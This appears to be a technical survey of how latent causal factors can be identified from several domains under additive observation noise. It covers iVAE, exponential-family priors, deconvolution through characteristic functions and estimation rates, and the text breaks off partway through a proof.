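# Identifying latent causal factors from several domains with additive noise and exponential-family priors

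## Hidden factors, several domains and what counts as recovering them

Latent factors are unobserved variables that help generate observed data. A photograph contains millions of pixel values, but a few factors may explain much of the difference between photographs, such as the animal in the picture, its pose, the ground it stands on and the light. Identifying the factors means working out from the data what they are and how they produce it. Data from a single source are generally not enough, because very different sets of factors can generate the same observations. Having data from several sources helps when the factors follow different distributions in each. The theory concerns which conditions are then sufficient to identify the factors, and how much about them remains undetermined under those conditions.

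Researchers call each source of data a domain, or an environment. *Recovering Latent Causal Factor for Generalization to Distributional Shifts* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the setting with photographs of cats and dogs on grass or on snow. Suppose one photographer goes out on sunny mornings and mostly photographs dogs on grass, while another prefers snowy evenings and photographs cats on snow. Each photographer is a domain, and the learner receives a record of who took each picture but no other information about the photographers' habits. A classifier trained on the pooled pictures may learn to treat grass as a sign of a dog, and it will then fail on pictures from a photographer whose dogs stand in snow. A learner that had recovered the factors could distinguish the animal from the background and base its answer on the animal.

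### The model

Most of the work starts from one equation:

x = f(z) + ε

The observation x is a list of d numbers, such as pixel values, and z is a list of n latent factors, with n no larger than d. The mixing function f turns the factors into a noise-free observation. The observation noise ε, such as the grain of a camera sensor, is independent of the factors. The theory requires f to be injective, meaning that different settings of the factors always give different noise-free observations, but f can otherwise be arbitrarily complicated.

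All domains share f and the noise. What differs is the distribution of the factors, p(z | e), where e is the index of the domain. Each domain therefore has its own distribution of observations:

p(x | e) = ∫ p_ε(x − f(z)) p(z | e) dz

The assumption that all domains share f can fail. It requires a dog on snow to turn into pixels in the same way whoever holds the camera, so a photographer with a tinted lens would violate it unless the tint counted as another factor. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020) use this model in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, but they let the index be almost any variable that the learner observes alongside x, such as a class label or a position in time.

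Their theory also needs the factor distributions to have a particular shape. Within a domain the factors are independent of one another, and each follows an exponential family, which for a single factor z has the log-density

log p(z | e) = b(z) + λ₁(e)T₁(z) + … + λₖ(e)Tₖ(z) − a(e)

The functions T₁, …, Tₖ are the sufficient statistics, and their weights λ₁, …, λₖ are the natural parameters. The statistics and the base term b(z) are the same in every domain. The weights change from one domain to another, and so does a(e), the constant that makes the density integrate to one.

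The Gaussian distribution is the usual example. Its log-density contains −(z − μ)²/(2σ²), which expands to (μ/σ²)z − z²/(2σ²) plus a term without z. The sufficient statistics are therefore z and z², with natural parameters μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²). Suppose one factor measures how snowy the background is, with mean 0 and variance 1 for the first photographer and mean 2 and variance 4 for the second. The natural parameters are (0, −1/2) for the first and (1/2, −1/8) for the second. Identification proofs use differences between the domains' natural parameters, and subtracting the first from the second here gives (1/2, 3/8).

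The model fixes the number of statistics, k, in advance, and approximating a distribution well may take many. This weakens Khemakhem and colleagues' argument that the exponential-family assumption is mild because such families can approximate any distribution. The assumption that factors are independent within a domain is more visibly restrictive. In the photographs, animal and background go together even for a single photographer, which a product of separate distributions cannot express. Sun and colleagues handle this by adding another hidden variable, the time and weather of the outing. Animal and background are then independent given the outing, and a photographer's whole collection is a mixture over outings.

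### Identifiability and its grades

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the standard definition that a model is identifiable if two different parameter settings never produce the same distribution of observations. They illustrate it with a coin. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, enough tosses reveal it, so the model is identifiable. The model is not identifiable if a computer simulates the coin by drawing a Gaussian number with mean μ and standard deviation σ and reporting heads when the number is not negative, because the chance of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. For example, the settings (1, 1) and (2, 2) both give heads about 84% of the time, so no number of tosses can distinguish them.

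With several domains, the two models have to agree in every domain, so there are fewer pairs that a learner could confuse. Some ambiguity always remains, because a learner can renumber the factors, or measure snow in inches where the true model uses centimetres, and adjust f to compensate. Theorists therefore ask for uniqueness up to an equivalence class, a set of models that they agree to treat as the same. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) describes the remaining freedom as an indeterminacy set, which contains every transformation of the factors that the data cannot rule out. The set always includes the identity, which leaves the factors unchanged, so what matters is which other transformations it includes.

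In the table z stands for the true factors and ẑ for the learned ones.

| Class, from weak to strong | How true and learned factors are related | In the photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary mixing | ẑ = h(z) for some invertible h | Any learned factor may blend animal, pose and background in any way |
| Linear mixing of the statistics | T(z) = A T̃(ẑ) + c, with A an invertible matrix | The blending remains, but the statistics combine only as weighted sums |
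| Block | Each group of learned factors is an invertible function of one true group | Animal and background are apart; shape and pose may still blend within the animal group |
| Component-wise | Each learned factor is an invertible function of one true factor | One learned factor per true factor, in unknown order and on an unknown scale |

Recovery up to arbitrary mixing is close to no result, because it preserves the information in z but leaves unknown which learned factors contain which parts of it. Neither of the two middle rows, linear mixing and block recovery, is strictly stronger than the other. Linear mixing can spread the background over every learned factor, while block recovery keeps the background out of the animal group but allows complicated distortion within each group. Block recovery is therefore more useful for building a classifier that ignores the background. *A Dialogue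 between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) applies a similar standard, that the remaining ambiguity should be small enough for the learned factors or groups to keep a causal interpretation.

Khemakhem and colleagues prove results for the linear class and for a stricter class in which A is a block permutation matrix. Willetts and Paige (2021), in *I Don't Need u*, call these weak and strong identifiability. Each block contains the k statistics of one factor, such as z and z² for a Gaussian, so the stricter result is component-wise, meaning that it applies to individual factors rather than groups of factors.

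For Gaussian factors with changing means and variances, strong identifiability requires each factor z and its square z² to be weighted sums of the estimate ẑ and ẑ², plus a constant. If z contained a multiple of ẑ², then z² would contain ẑ⁴, which this form does not allow. So z = αẑ + c, and only the factor's scale and zero point are unknown. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) treats recovery up to order and scale as a separate grade, stronger than ordinary component-wise recovery. Other statistics leave more undetermined. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that in the simplest models, theory guarantees recovery of only the squares of the factors, so their signs are lost.

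A theorem can also guarantee more precise recovery for some factors than for others. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) divides the factors behind single-cell measurements into those whose noise varies across environments and those whose noise does not. It proves that the varying factors can be recovered individually, up to order, scale and a shift, but the invariant ones only as a group, up to an invertible linear transformation.

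### Why one domain is not enough

Take a single domain in which the factors follow N(0, I), that is, independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density depends only on the length of the vector z. A rotation R changes no lengths, so Rz has exactly the same distribution as z. Now replace the factors by z′ = Rz and the mixing function by f′ = f∘R⁻¹, which first undoes the rotation and then applies f. The output is

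f′(z′) = f(R⁻¹Rz) = f(z)

and every picture is unchanged. With two factors, animal and background, a rotation by 45 degrees gives z′₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and z′₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2. Each new factor is half animal and half background, yet the new model fits the photographs precisely as well as the old one. A million more photographs from the same domain would not help.

Khemakhem and colleagues show that the same construction works for any independent continuous factors, not only Gaussian ones. It passes each factor through its cumulative distribution function to make it uniform, transforms it into a Gaussian, rotates the Gaussian factors, and reverses the first two steps. The resulting factors have the same distribution as the originals but thoroughly mix them together.

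Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved the general point. If nothing limits the mixing function, there are always infinitely many ways to explain the data by independent factors, and the differences among them are not trivial ones of order and scale. A construction that Georges Darmois published in the early 1950s shows why. Given two observed variables x₁ and x₂, define

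g(x₁, x₂) = P(X₂ < x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

which is the rank of x₂ among the cases that share the same x₁. For continuous variables this rank is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever x₁ may be, so it is independent of x₁. The pair (x₁, g) then qualifies as a pair of independent factors. But x₁ was an arbitrary choice, and it could be the brightness of one pixel in the corner. Independence by itself therefore cannot single out the factors that produced the data.

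One remedy is to restrict f. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that for two factors, under some further assumptions, the solution is unique up to a rotation if f preserves angles. The map from scenes to pixels probably doesn't preserve angles, so the other remedy is to use several domains. Suppose that a second photographer's factors have variances 1 and 4 instead of 1 and 1. The 45-degree rotation still gives independent factors for the first photographer, but for the second it gives factors with variance 2.5 each and covariance 1.5. These are not independent, so the model excludes them. This argument requires the learner to know which photographer took each picture. If the pictures are pooled without that information, they form a single distribution, and the 1999 result applies again.

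Factor analysis, the classical linear version of the model, has the rotation problem whenever its factors are Gaussian. Independent component analysis (ICA) solved it by requiring independent, non-Gaussian factors, but the 1999 result showed that this requirement is not enough when the mixing is nonlinear. In 2016 and 2017 Hyvärinen and Morioka obtained identifiable nonlinear models from time series, first by using changes in the factors' distributions between segments and then by using dependence over time. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner replaced the time segment with any suitable observed variable. In 2019 Khemakhem and colleagues applied these ideas to the variational autoencoder, in which one neural network infers latent factors from data and another generates data from factors. They named the result iVAE, for identifiable variational autoencoder. Causal versions followed from 2020, including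 the Latent Causal Invariance Model (LaCIM) of Sun and colleagues, which separates the causes of a label from their context.

### What a theorem promises and what a fit delivers

Hyvärinen and colleagues stress that identifiability is a property of a model, not of the method used to estimate it. The definition compares exact distributions, which a learner could know only from unlimited data. Estimation means finding good parameters from the data available. Khemakhem and colleagues connect the two with a consistency theorem, which states that iVAE converges to the true parameters, up to the equivalence class, as the amount of data grows without limit. Willetts and Paige list what this requires: a generative network that can represent any function, a family of approximate posteriors that contains the true one, infinite data, and training that finds the global maximum. In practice, data are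 always finite, and one can seldom confirm that a neural network has reached the global maximum.

Agreement between repeated fits also does not show that a method has recovered the true factors, because a method with a consistent bias could return the same wrong factors every time. Willetts and Paige retrained several kinds of model on the same data. They found that models which learn their own clusters, without domain labels, gave representations about as repeatable as those of iVAE, but this is evidence only about the stability of training.

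The theorems also assume that the model is true. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) makes this assumption explicit in defining structural identifiability as the ability to recover parts of the true generating process if that process matches the model. In linear ICA, for example, if linear mixing of independent components did not produce the data, there may be no such decomposition to find. When there is noise, even a correct, identifiable model does not reveal the exact factors behind each picture, because several values of z could have produced the same x. The learner can recover only the probability of each value, again up to the equivalence class.

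The phrase "additive noise" has two uses in this literature. In x = f(z) + ε, the noise ε is added to the picture of the scene and leaves the scene itself unchanged. Sun and colleagues make the same assumption about the picture and, in their main theorem, about a numerical label as well. In an additive noise model, by contrast, each variable is a function of its causes plus an independent disturbance. A latent additive noise model applies this to the hidden factors. If air temperature z₁ affects snow depth z₂, the model has z₂ = g(z₁) + n₂, where n₂ might stand for the effect of wind. Because n₂ changes how much snow there is, a learner trying to recover the true scene must keep n₂ but remove ε.

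## Removing observation noise by deconvolution

The learner observes x = f(z) + ε, but only f(z) carries information about the factors. Proofs of identifiability therefore usually begin by showing that two models with the same distribution of noisy observations must also have the same distribution of noise-free ones. This step, called deconvolution, recovers a signal's distribution from the distribution of the signal plus independent noise. In the photographs, the signal is the picture that a camera without grain would have taken. Deconvolution recovers how often each such picture occurs in a photographer's collection, but it does not remove the grain from any particular photograph.

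### The argument line by line

Khemakhem and colleagues use deconvolution as the opening step in the proof of their main theorem. Suppose that a model with mixing function f and factor distributions p(z | e) produces the same observations, in every domain e, as a rival model with f̃ and p̃(z | e). Written out, this means that for all x and e

∫ p_ε(x − f(z)) p(z | e) dz = ∫ p_ε(x − f̃(z)) p̃(z | e) dz

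The next line replaces the integral over factors by an integral over noise-free observations. Let q_e be the distribution of f(z) in domain e, and let q̃_e be the distribution of f̃(z) in the rival model. Then

q_e ∗ p_ε = q̃_e ∗ p_ε

The star stands for convolution, which replaces each noise-free value with a copy of the noise distribution centred on that value and adds up the copies. For example, if a pixel's noise-free value is 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the grain adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability, the observed value is −1, 1, 9 or 11, each with probability 1/4.

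Convolutions are awkward to undo directly, so the proof turns to characteristic functions. The characteristic function of a random vector y is φ(ω) = E[exp(iω·y)], the average over the distribution of a wave with frequency ω. These averages, taken at all frequencies, determine the distribution completely. Because the noise is independent of the signal, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

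E[exp(iω·(f(z) + ε))] = E[exp(iω·f(z))] × E[exp(iω·ε)]

Convolution has become multiplication, and the equality between the two models now reads

φ_q(ω) φ_ε(ω) = φ_q̃(ω) φ_ε(ω)

where φ_q and φ_q̃ belong to q_e and q̃_e. Wherever φ_ε(ω) is not zero, both sides can be divided by it. If the zeros of φ_ε take up no volume, then φ_q and φ_q̃ agree at almost every frequency. Characteristic functions are continuous, so they agree at the remaining frequencies too, and therefore q_e = q̃_e.

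The argument treats each domain separately and does not use differences between domains, exponential families or independence among the factors. It therefore shows only that f(z) has the same distribution in both models. The models may still differ in f and z. For instance, deconvolution cannot rule out the rotation of Gaussian factors described earlier.

### When the noise-free data fill only a surface

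If x has as many dimensions as z, the density of f(z) follows from the change-of-variables formula, which multiplies the density of the factors by the absolute value of the determinant of the Jacobian of f⁻¹, its matrix of partial derivatives. This determinant measures how much f⁻¹ stretches or shrinks small volumes. With thousands of pixels and a few factors, the Jacobian is not square and has no determinant, and the noise-free pictures lie on an n-dimensional surface in the d-dimensional space of all pictures.

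Khemakhem and colleagues replace the determinant with the matrix volume, the product of the matrix's singular values. For a matrix J with full column rank, this equals √det(JᵀJ). For example, with one factor, two pixels and f(z) = (3z, 4z), the noise-free pictures lie on a line, and a step of 1 in z moves the picture by √(3² + 4²) = 5 along it. The density per unit of length on the line is therefore the density of z divided by 5. On a curved surface, the stretching varies from place to place, so the density of z is divided by the stretching factor at each point.

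One line of the published proof writes the convolution as an integral over the whole d-dimensional space. Taken literally, this integral would vanish, because a surface of lower dimension has zero volume in that space. However, every probability distribution has a characteristic function, even one confined to a surface, so the cancellation works for the distributions themselves and needs no density in d dimensions. Two equal distributions put their probability in the same place, so the conclusion also covers the location of the surface. Since f and f̃ are both injective, the later steps of the proof can then compare them.

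*Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) handles the mismatch in dimensions by taking the surface itself as the data space, which makes the mixing function a one-to-one map onto it. This description fits the noise-free pictures but not the observed ones, because noise that is independent from pixel to pixel moves a picture off the surface in directions that no change in the factors could produce.

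### Which kinds of noise allow the cancellation

"Nonzero almost everywhere" means that the set of frequencies where φ_ε is zero has zero volume. Gaussian noise with variance σ² has the characteristic function exp(−σ²ω²/2), which is never zero. Noise that is uniform on [−a, a] has the characteristic function sin(aω)/(aω), which is zero at every nonzero integer multiple of π/a. The data contain no information about the signal at these isolated frequencies, but the signal's characteristic function is continuous, so its values at neighbouring frequencies determine the missing ones. If every pixel has independent uniform noise, the zeros form flat sheets in the space of frequencies, which also have zero volume.

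Most familiar noise passes for a general reason. If the tails of the noise fall off at least exponentially, then φ_ε is an analytic function, and an analytic function that equals 1 at ω = 0 can vanish only on a set of zero volume. All bounded noise is of this kind. A failure therefore requires heavy tails, as in noise with the density

p_ε(x) = (1 − cos x)/(πx²)

which has no mean. Its characteristic function is 1 − |ω| between −1 and 1, and zero everywhere outside that interval. It erases all information about the signal at frequencies above 1.

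Two very different signals can then produce the same observed distribution. Let signal A have the same density as the noise, so that its characteristic function is also 1 − |ω| on [−1, 1] and zero outside. Let signal B be 0 with probability 1/2, and let it take each of the values kπ and −kπ with probability 2/(π²k²) for k = 1, 3, 5 and so on. The characteristic function of B is a triangular wave with period 2 that also equals 1 − |ω| on [−1, 1]. Adding the noise gives both signals the characteristic function (1 − |ω|)² on [−1, 1] and zero elsewhere, so the observed distributions are identical, although A is continuous and B is discrete. Adding the same independent Gaussian variable to both signals gives a pair with smooth densities that are also indistinguishable after the noise is added.

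The condition is sufficient for the proof but not necessary for identifiability. Noise that violates it can make some pairs of signals indistinguishable, but the exponential-family model's other assumptions might exclude one signal from such a pair. The condition is also slightly misplaced as printed in Khemakhem and colleagues' theorem. It restricts the zeros of φ_ε among points in the image of f, but the proof divides by φ_ε as a function of frequency, so the set of frequencies where φ_ε is zero must have zero volume.

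The causal models rely on the same condition. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020), who introduced LaCIM in *Latent Causal Invariant Model*, require it of the noise in both the picture and a numerical label, because their model includes both. Liu and colleagues accept either this condition or noise whose variance shrinks towards zero. With shrinking noise, their result holds only in the limit, but they also give a version for small but nonzero noise, in which the learned model approximately matches the true one.

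### Why the noise distribution has to be known

The cancellation uses the same φ_ε on both sides, which amounts to assuming that both models have the same noise. Khemakhem and colleagues list the mixing function, the sufficient statistics and the natural parameters as the parameters of their model, but not the noise distribution. *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (Hälvä, Le Corff and colleagues, 2021) accordingly describes iVAE as assuming that the noise distribution is exactly known. Sun and colleagues also leave the noise out of their list of parameters for LaCIM.

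If the learner has to estimate the noise as well, the data may not determine its variance. Suppose a single pixel has f(z) = z, a Gaussian factor with mean 0, and Gaussian noise, and its observed variance is 5 in one domain and 10 in another. Variances of independent variables add, so signal variances of 4 and 9 with a noise variance of 1 fit the data as well as signal variances of 3 and 8 with a noise variance of 2. Any noise variance s between 0 and 5 works, with signal variances of 5 − s and 10 − s.

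The domain with variance 10 does not determine the noise variance, because it adds one equation and one new unknown. A further domain with an observed variance of 17 would add the equation v + s = 17 and the unknown v. However many domains there are, the data determine the differences between the signal variances and an upper limit on the noise, but not the noise itself. Rescaling the factor does not remove the error either. The learner can measure the factor on any scale, so only the ratio between the signal variances matters, and this ratio is 9/4 = 2.25 with one choice of noise and 8/3 ≈ 2.67 with the other.

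If the assumed noise distribution is wrong, the average squared error of a standard deconvolution estimator can grow without limit, according to a 2004 result by Alexander Meister cited in *Deconvolution with unknown noise distribution is possible for multivariate signals* (Gassiat, Le Corff and Lehéricy, 2020). A researcher who relies on the iVAE theorem therefore needs separate evidence about the noise, such as from calibrating the camera on a blank target.

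### Recovering an unknown noise distribution

Noise can also be distinguished from signal by its independence across parts of an observation. Gassiat and colleagues consider an observation that splits into two blocks with independent noise. For a photograph, the blocks could be the left and right halves. The grain in one half is independent of the grain in the other, but the two halves of the scene are related because the same weather and light affect both. Any dependence between the two observed halves must then come from the scene.

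Characteristic functions make this precise. Let Φ(t₁, t₂) be the joint characteristic function of the two signal blocks, and let φ₁ and φ₂ be those of their noises. The data give the product Φ(t₁, t₂)φ₁(t₁)φ₂(t₂). Setting t₂ to zero gives Φ(t₁, 0)φ₁(t₁), and setting t₁ to zero gives Φ(0, t₂)φ₂(t₂). Dividing the joint function by the product of these two leaves

Φ(t₁, t₂) / [Φ(t₁, 0) Φ(0, t₂)]

from which both noise terms have disappeared. The division is safe near zero frequency, where no characteristic function vanishes. If the blocks of the signal are independent, the ratio is always 1 and gives no information, so the method needs them to be dependent.

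Getting from this ratio to the signal takes a further assumption about tails. Gassiat and colleagues require constants A and B and an exponent ρ < 2 such that

E[exp(λ·X)] ≤ A exp(B‖λ‖^ρ) for all λ

where X is the signal. Bounded signals satisfy this with ρ = 1, while a Gaussian signal needs ρ = 2 and so fails. Under the condition, Φ extends to complex frequencies, where it generally has zeros. A classical theorem of Hadamard's states that the zeros of such a function determine it up to a factor exp(Q), where Q is a polynomial of degree no higher than ρ. With ρ below 2, the polynomial is at most linear, and a linear Q only shifts the distribution by a constant. The result is that the distributions of both signal and noise are identifiable up to a shift, with no assumption on the noise beyond its independence. Knowing that the noise has mean zero removes the shift.

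The dependence between blocks must also be such that for every complex value of t₁, some t₂ makes Φ(t₁, t₂) nonzero, and the same must hold with the blocks exchanged. This can fail if part of the signal affects only one block. Suppose a flickering lamp adds brightness to the left half of each photograph, independently of everything else in the scene. Statistically, the lamp behaves like noise in the left half, so the method cannot attribute it to the scene. For linear mixing, Gassiat and colleagues therefore require a known split of the observed variables into two groups, with every hidden component affecting both.

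The method is easiest to apply to repeated measurements. If a photographer takes two pictures of an unchanged scene, the signals are identical and only the grain differs. The covariance between the pictures then equals the variance of the signal. In the example above, a variance of 5 and a covariance of 4 would mean that the signal has variance 4 and the noise variance 1. Gassiat and colleagues prove that two repetitions are enough for any signal with tails lighter than Gaussian. An older result by Ignacy Kotlarski (1967) instead assumes that the characteristic function of the observations has no zeros, which covers the Gaussian example.

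Hälvä and colleagues extend the method to nonlinear ICA for data with structure in time or space, such as brain recordings, in which the factors at one moment depend on those at another. They assume that the noise at different moments is independent and follows the same distribution. At any single moment, the noise may have any distribution and may be correlated between sensors. They allow any exponent ρ < 3, which means that the probability of a noise-free value larger than t must fall at least as fast as exp(−B′t^r) for some r > 3/2. A Gaussian has r = 2, so the noise-free data may have somewhat heavier tails than a Gaussian. Their second condition is a technical form of dependence between the noise-free data at two moments.

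If ρ is allowed up to 3, Q can be quadratic. A factor exp(−cω²) is the characteristic function of a Gaussian variable, so a Gaussian piece can move between the signal and the noise without changing the data, as the piece with variance 1 does in the variance example. Hälvä and colleagues exclude this with a third condition, that no weighted sum of the noise-free measurements may contain an independent Gaussian component. They concede that this condition is hard to interpret in practice, but they give cases in which it holds, such as when the values of f are bounded. Pixel intensities have a minimum and a maximum, so photographs meet the condition even if the factors behind them are Gaussian, provided that the limits apply to the noise-free picture and not only to what the sensor records.

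Their theorem does not use domain labels, but its reasoning also applies to domains that share one noise distribution. Dividing the characteristic function of the observations in one domain by that in another cancels φ_ε and leaves the ratio of the two noise-free functions. If the tails satisfy the same bound and these functions have no complex zeros in common, the ratio determines each of them up to a shared shift and a shared Gaussian factor. Further domains can therefore help separate signal from noise, unless all the signals contain a Gaussian component. The example with variances of 5 and 10 is the worst case because both signals are entirely Gaussian.

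The experiments test only part of this theory, because Hälvä and colleagues fitted a time-series model that assumes Gaussian noise, while the theory allows any noise distribution. They compared several models on simulated series of 100,000 time points, measuring how well the estimated noise-free data correlated with the true values. A purely linear model performed well, as did an iVAE given the true hidden states. The authors conclude that good denoising does not require identifiable factors. This agrees with the proof, where deconvolution recovers f(z) but does not determine the factors.

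### Noise that is not additive or depends on the signal

Both theorems on unknown noise still assume that the noise is additive and independent of the signal, and Hälvä and colleagues list this among the limitations of their theory. Real cameras violate it to some degree, since the random arrival of photons produces more variation in bright areas than in dark ones. If the noise depends on the noise-free value y, the characteristic function of the observations becomes

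E[exp(iω·y) φ_ε|y(ω)]

where φ_ε|y is the characteristic function of the noise given y. The noise term stays inside the average, and nothing cancels.

When positive noise multiplies a positive signal, taking logarithms makes the noise additive, since log x = log f(z) + log ε, and log f is injective whenever f is. The noise in photon counts that follow a Poisson distribution with mean y is not additive, but a different proof shows that the distribution of the counts still determines the distribution of y. No method can handle noise that may depend on the signal in an arbitrary way, because any mixing function f′ then fits any data if the learner defines the noise as x − f′(z).

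Khemakhem and colleagues claimed in the published version of their paper that their identifiability result extends to discrete data, to which the model x = f(z) + ε with continuous noise does not apply. They later found a mistake in the proof and withdrew the claim in a corrigendum. Their simulations still suggest that identification may be possible with discrete data, but they expect it to need a different kind of proof.

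Another approach is to leave observation noise out of the model and treat every source of randomness as a latent factor. Hälvä and colleagues consider this unsuitable for cleaning data. It also conflicts with the assumption that the mixing function is injective. If each of d pixels has its own noise, the model has n + d continuous latent variables but only d observed ones, and no continuous function can map every setting of the latent variables to a different observation.

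### The statistical cost

Cancelling φ_ε requires only that it is not zero. Estimation is harder, because the learner has a finite sample and must divide by a number that may be extremely small. With n observations, the estimated characteristic function of x has a random error of about 1/√n at each frequency. Dividing by φ_ε(ω) to obtain the signal's characteristic function divides the error by φ_ε(ω) too. For Gaussian noise with variance σ², this multiplies the error by exp(σ²ω²/2), so the estimate is useful only up to a frequency of about

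ω = √(log n)/σ

With σ = 1, a million observations allow frequencies up to about 3.7, and a trillion observations allow frequencies up to about 5.3.

High frequencies correspond to fine detail in the signal's distribution, such as two narrow peaks close together. Suppose the distribution is broad and smooth apart from a faint ripple with frequency ω. The noise multiplies the ripple's amplitude by φ_ε(ω), so the number of observations needed to detect it grows by a factor of 1/φ_ε(ω)². This holds for every method, because it follows from how similar the observed distributions are with and without the ripple. The table gives this factor for Gaussian and Laplace noise with variance 1. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and exponential tails, and its characteristic function falls off much more slowly than the Gaussian's.

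| Frequency of the ripple | Wavelength, in standard deviations of the noise | Factor for Gaussian noise | Factor for Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 8,100 | 30 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 72 billion | 180 |

Laplace and Gaussian noise both satisfy the condition of the identifiability theorem, but detail that can be recovered under Laplace noise with 180 times as many observations cannot be recovered in practice under Gaussian noise. Raymond Carroll and Peter Hall in 1988 and Jianqing Fan in 1991 studied the best rates that any estimator can achieve when the noise distribution is known, which depend on how fast φ_ε decays. In the Gaussian case, an estimator that discards everything above the usable frequency has a squared error that shrinks like (log n)^(−β), where β measures the smoothness of the signal's density. For β = 1, increasing the number of observations from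 a thousand to a million only halves the squared error, because log n only doubles.

Gassiat and colleagues construct an estimator for the case of unknown noise. It first estimates the signal's characteristic function near zero frequency, by looking for a function that satisfies the noise-free ratio given above as closely as possible. It then extends the estimate to higher frequencies with a polynomial and transforms the result back into a density. The squared error shrinks like

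(log n / log log n)^(−2β/ρ)

and they prove a matching lower bound. For a bounded signal with β = 1, going from a million observations to a billion would reduce the error by only about 40%. The formula contains no property of the noise, and not knowing the noise costs nothing in the rate compared with Meister's earlier estimator for bounded signals, which needs the noise's characteristic function on an interval around zero. The rate is even somewhat better for bounded signals than the (log n)^(−β) above. The reason is the assumption of light tails, which makes it possible to infer high frequencies from low ones. Gassiat and colleagues do not offer a practical algorithm, and they leave a stable and efficient implementation to future work.

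These slow rates apply when the signal's density can have almost any smooth shape. Estimation can be fast if the signal's distribution is known to belong to a narrow family. For example, if the learner knows that the signal is Gaussian and the noise variance is 1, it can estimate the signal's variance by subtracting 1 from the observed variance. With 10,000 observations, an observed variance of 5 has a standard error of about 0.07. The models in this field lie between these extremes. Their factors follow simple exponential families, but f is a flexible neural network, so the distribution of f(z) can be very complicated.

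High-dimensional observations make the problem easier in one respect. If a factor changes the brightness of all 10,000 pixels in a picture by the same amount, and each pixel has independent noise with standard deviation 1, the average over the pixels has noise with standard deviation 0.01. This noise increases the number of observations needed to estimate a ripple of frequency 5 in the factor's distribution by about 0.25%, instead of multiplying it by 72 billion. But averaging the pixels correctly requires knowing how the factor affects them, which f determines, and f is also unknown.

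## Using differences between domains to identify the factors

After deconvolution, the true model and any other model that fits the data give the same distribution of noise-free observations in every domain, but they may disagree about the factors behind them. Khemakhem and colleagues narrow down the possible factors by comparing domains. The probability density of a noise-free observation depends on the mixing function and on the distribution of the factors. Only the distribution of the factors differs between domains, so dividing an observation's density in one domain by its density in another cancels the factor by which the unknown mixing function changes volume.

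### From equal distributions to a linear equation

Let x now stand for a noise-free picture, z = f⁻¹(x) for the true factors behind it, and ẑ = f̃⁻¹(x) for the factors that a rival model assigns to it. The log-density of x in domain e is

log q_e(x) = log V(x) + b(z) + λ(e)·T(z) − a(e)

V(x) corrects for how much f stretches or shrinks volumes around that picture. T(z) lists the k statistics of each of the n factors, so it has nk entries, and λ(e) lists their weights. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. b(z) is the sum of the factors' base terms, and a(e) is the sum of their normalizing constants.

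V(x) and b(z) are the same in every domain. Choosing one domain as a reference, numbering it 0 and subtracting its equation therefore removes both:

log q_e(x) − log q₀(x) = [λ(e) − λ(0)]·T(z) − [a(e) − a(0)]

The left side is the logarithm of the ratio of how common the picture is in domain e to how common it is in the reference domain. In the earlier example, the two photographers' natural parameters for the snow factor differed by (1/2, 3/8) and their normalizing constants by 1.19, so the log-ratio is z/2 + 3z²/8 − 1.19. At snow level z = 2 this equals 1.31, so such scenes, and hence the pictures of them, are about 3.7 times as common in the second collection.

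The rival model must give the same ratio for every picture, since it has the same distributions. Each domain other than the reference therefore gives one equation between T(z) and the rival's T̃(ẑ). Let L be the matrix whose columns are the differences λ(1) − λ(0), …, λ(nk) − λ(0), and let L̃ be the rival's version. Together, nk such equations say that

LᵀT(z) = L̃ᵀT̃(ẑ) + r

where r collects the normalizing constants. If L is invertible, multiplying by the inverse of Lᵀ gives

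T(z) = A T̃(ẑ) + c

with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L̃ᵀ and c = (Lᵀ)⁻¹r. This is the linear class in the table of the first section. The invertibility of L is the diversity condition.

The proof must still show that A is invertible, because it assumes nothing about the rank of L̃. Suppose wᵀA = 0 for some nonzero vector w. Then wᵀT(z) would be the same for every picture. Because each factor can vary while the others stay fixed, some weighted sum of a single factor's statistics would also be constant, which the theorem's assumptions exclude. Khemakhem and colleagues reach the same conclusion by differentiating the equation at k suitable values of each factor.

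For the exponential-family model described earlier, their first theorem makes four assumptions:

- The characteristic function of the noise is nonzero almost everywhere.
- The mixing function f is injective.
- The sufficient statistics are differentiable almost everywhere, and those of each factor are linearly independent on every set of positive size.
- There are nk + 1 domains for which L is invertible.

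Under these assumptions, f, T and λ are identifiable up to linear mixing of the statistics. The proof requires slightly more than linear independence of each factor's statistics, namely that no weighted sum of them is constant on a set of positive measure. The Gaussian, Laplace, gamma and beta families meet this requirement, but a family with the statistics min(0, z) and max(0, z) does not, since the first is constant for all positive z.

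Khemakhem and colleagues also give a version for an index u that varies continuously, such as a set of weather readings. It replaces the differences between domains with the derivatives of λ(u) at a single point. The matrix of derivatives can have full rank only if u has at least nk dimensions, so this version doesn't help when u is a single number such as time. The original version can still apply, because different times can serve as different domains.

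### From linear mixing to separate factors

Under the linear equation, each learned factor can mix all the true ones. Two further theorems give conditions under which A must be a block permutation matrix, so that each learned factor corresponds to only one true factor.

The second theorem covers k ≥ 2. It adds the assumptions that the statistics are twice differentiable and that f has all its second-order cross derivatives, meaning derivatives with respect to one factor and then another. Gaussian factors show how the proof works. Solving the linear equation for the learned statistics makes both ẑ₁ and ẑ₁² into sums of terms that each depend on only one true factor. Differentiating such a sum with respect to z₁ and then z₂ gives zero. For ẑ₁ this means

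∂²ẑ₁/∂z₁∂z₂ = 0

and for ẑ₁² it means

2(∂ẑ₁/∂z₁)(∂ẑ₁/∂z₂) + 2ẑ₁ ∂²ẑ₁/∂z₁∂z₂ = 0

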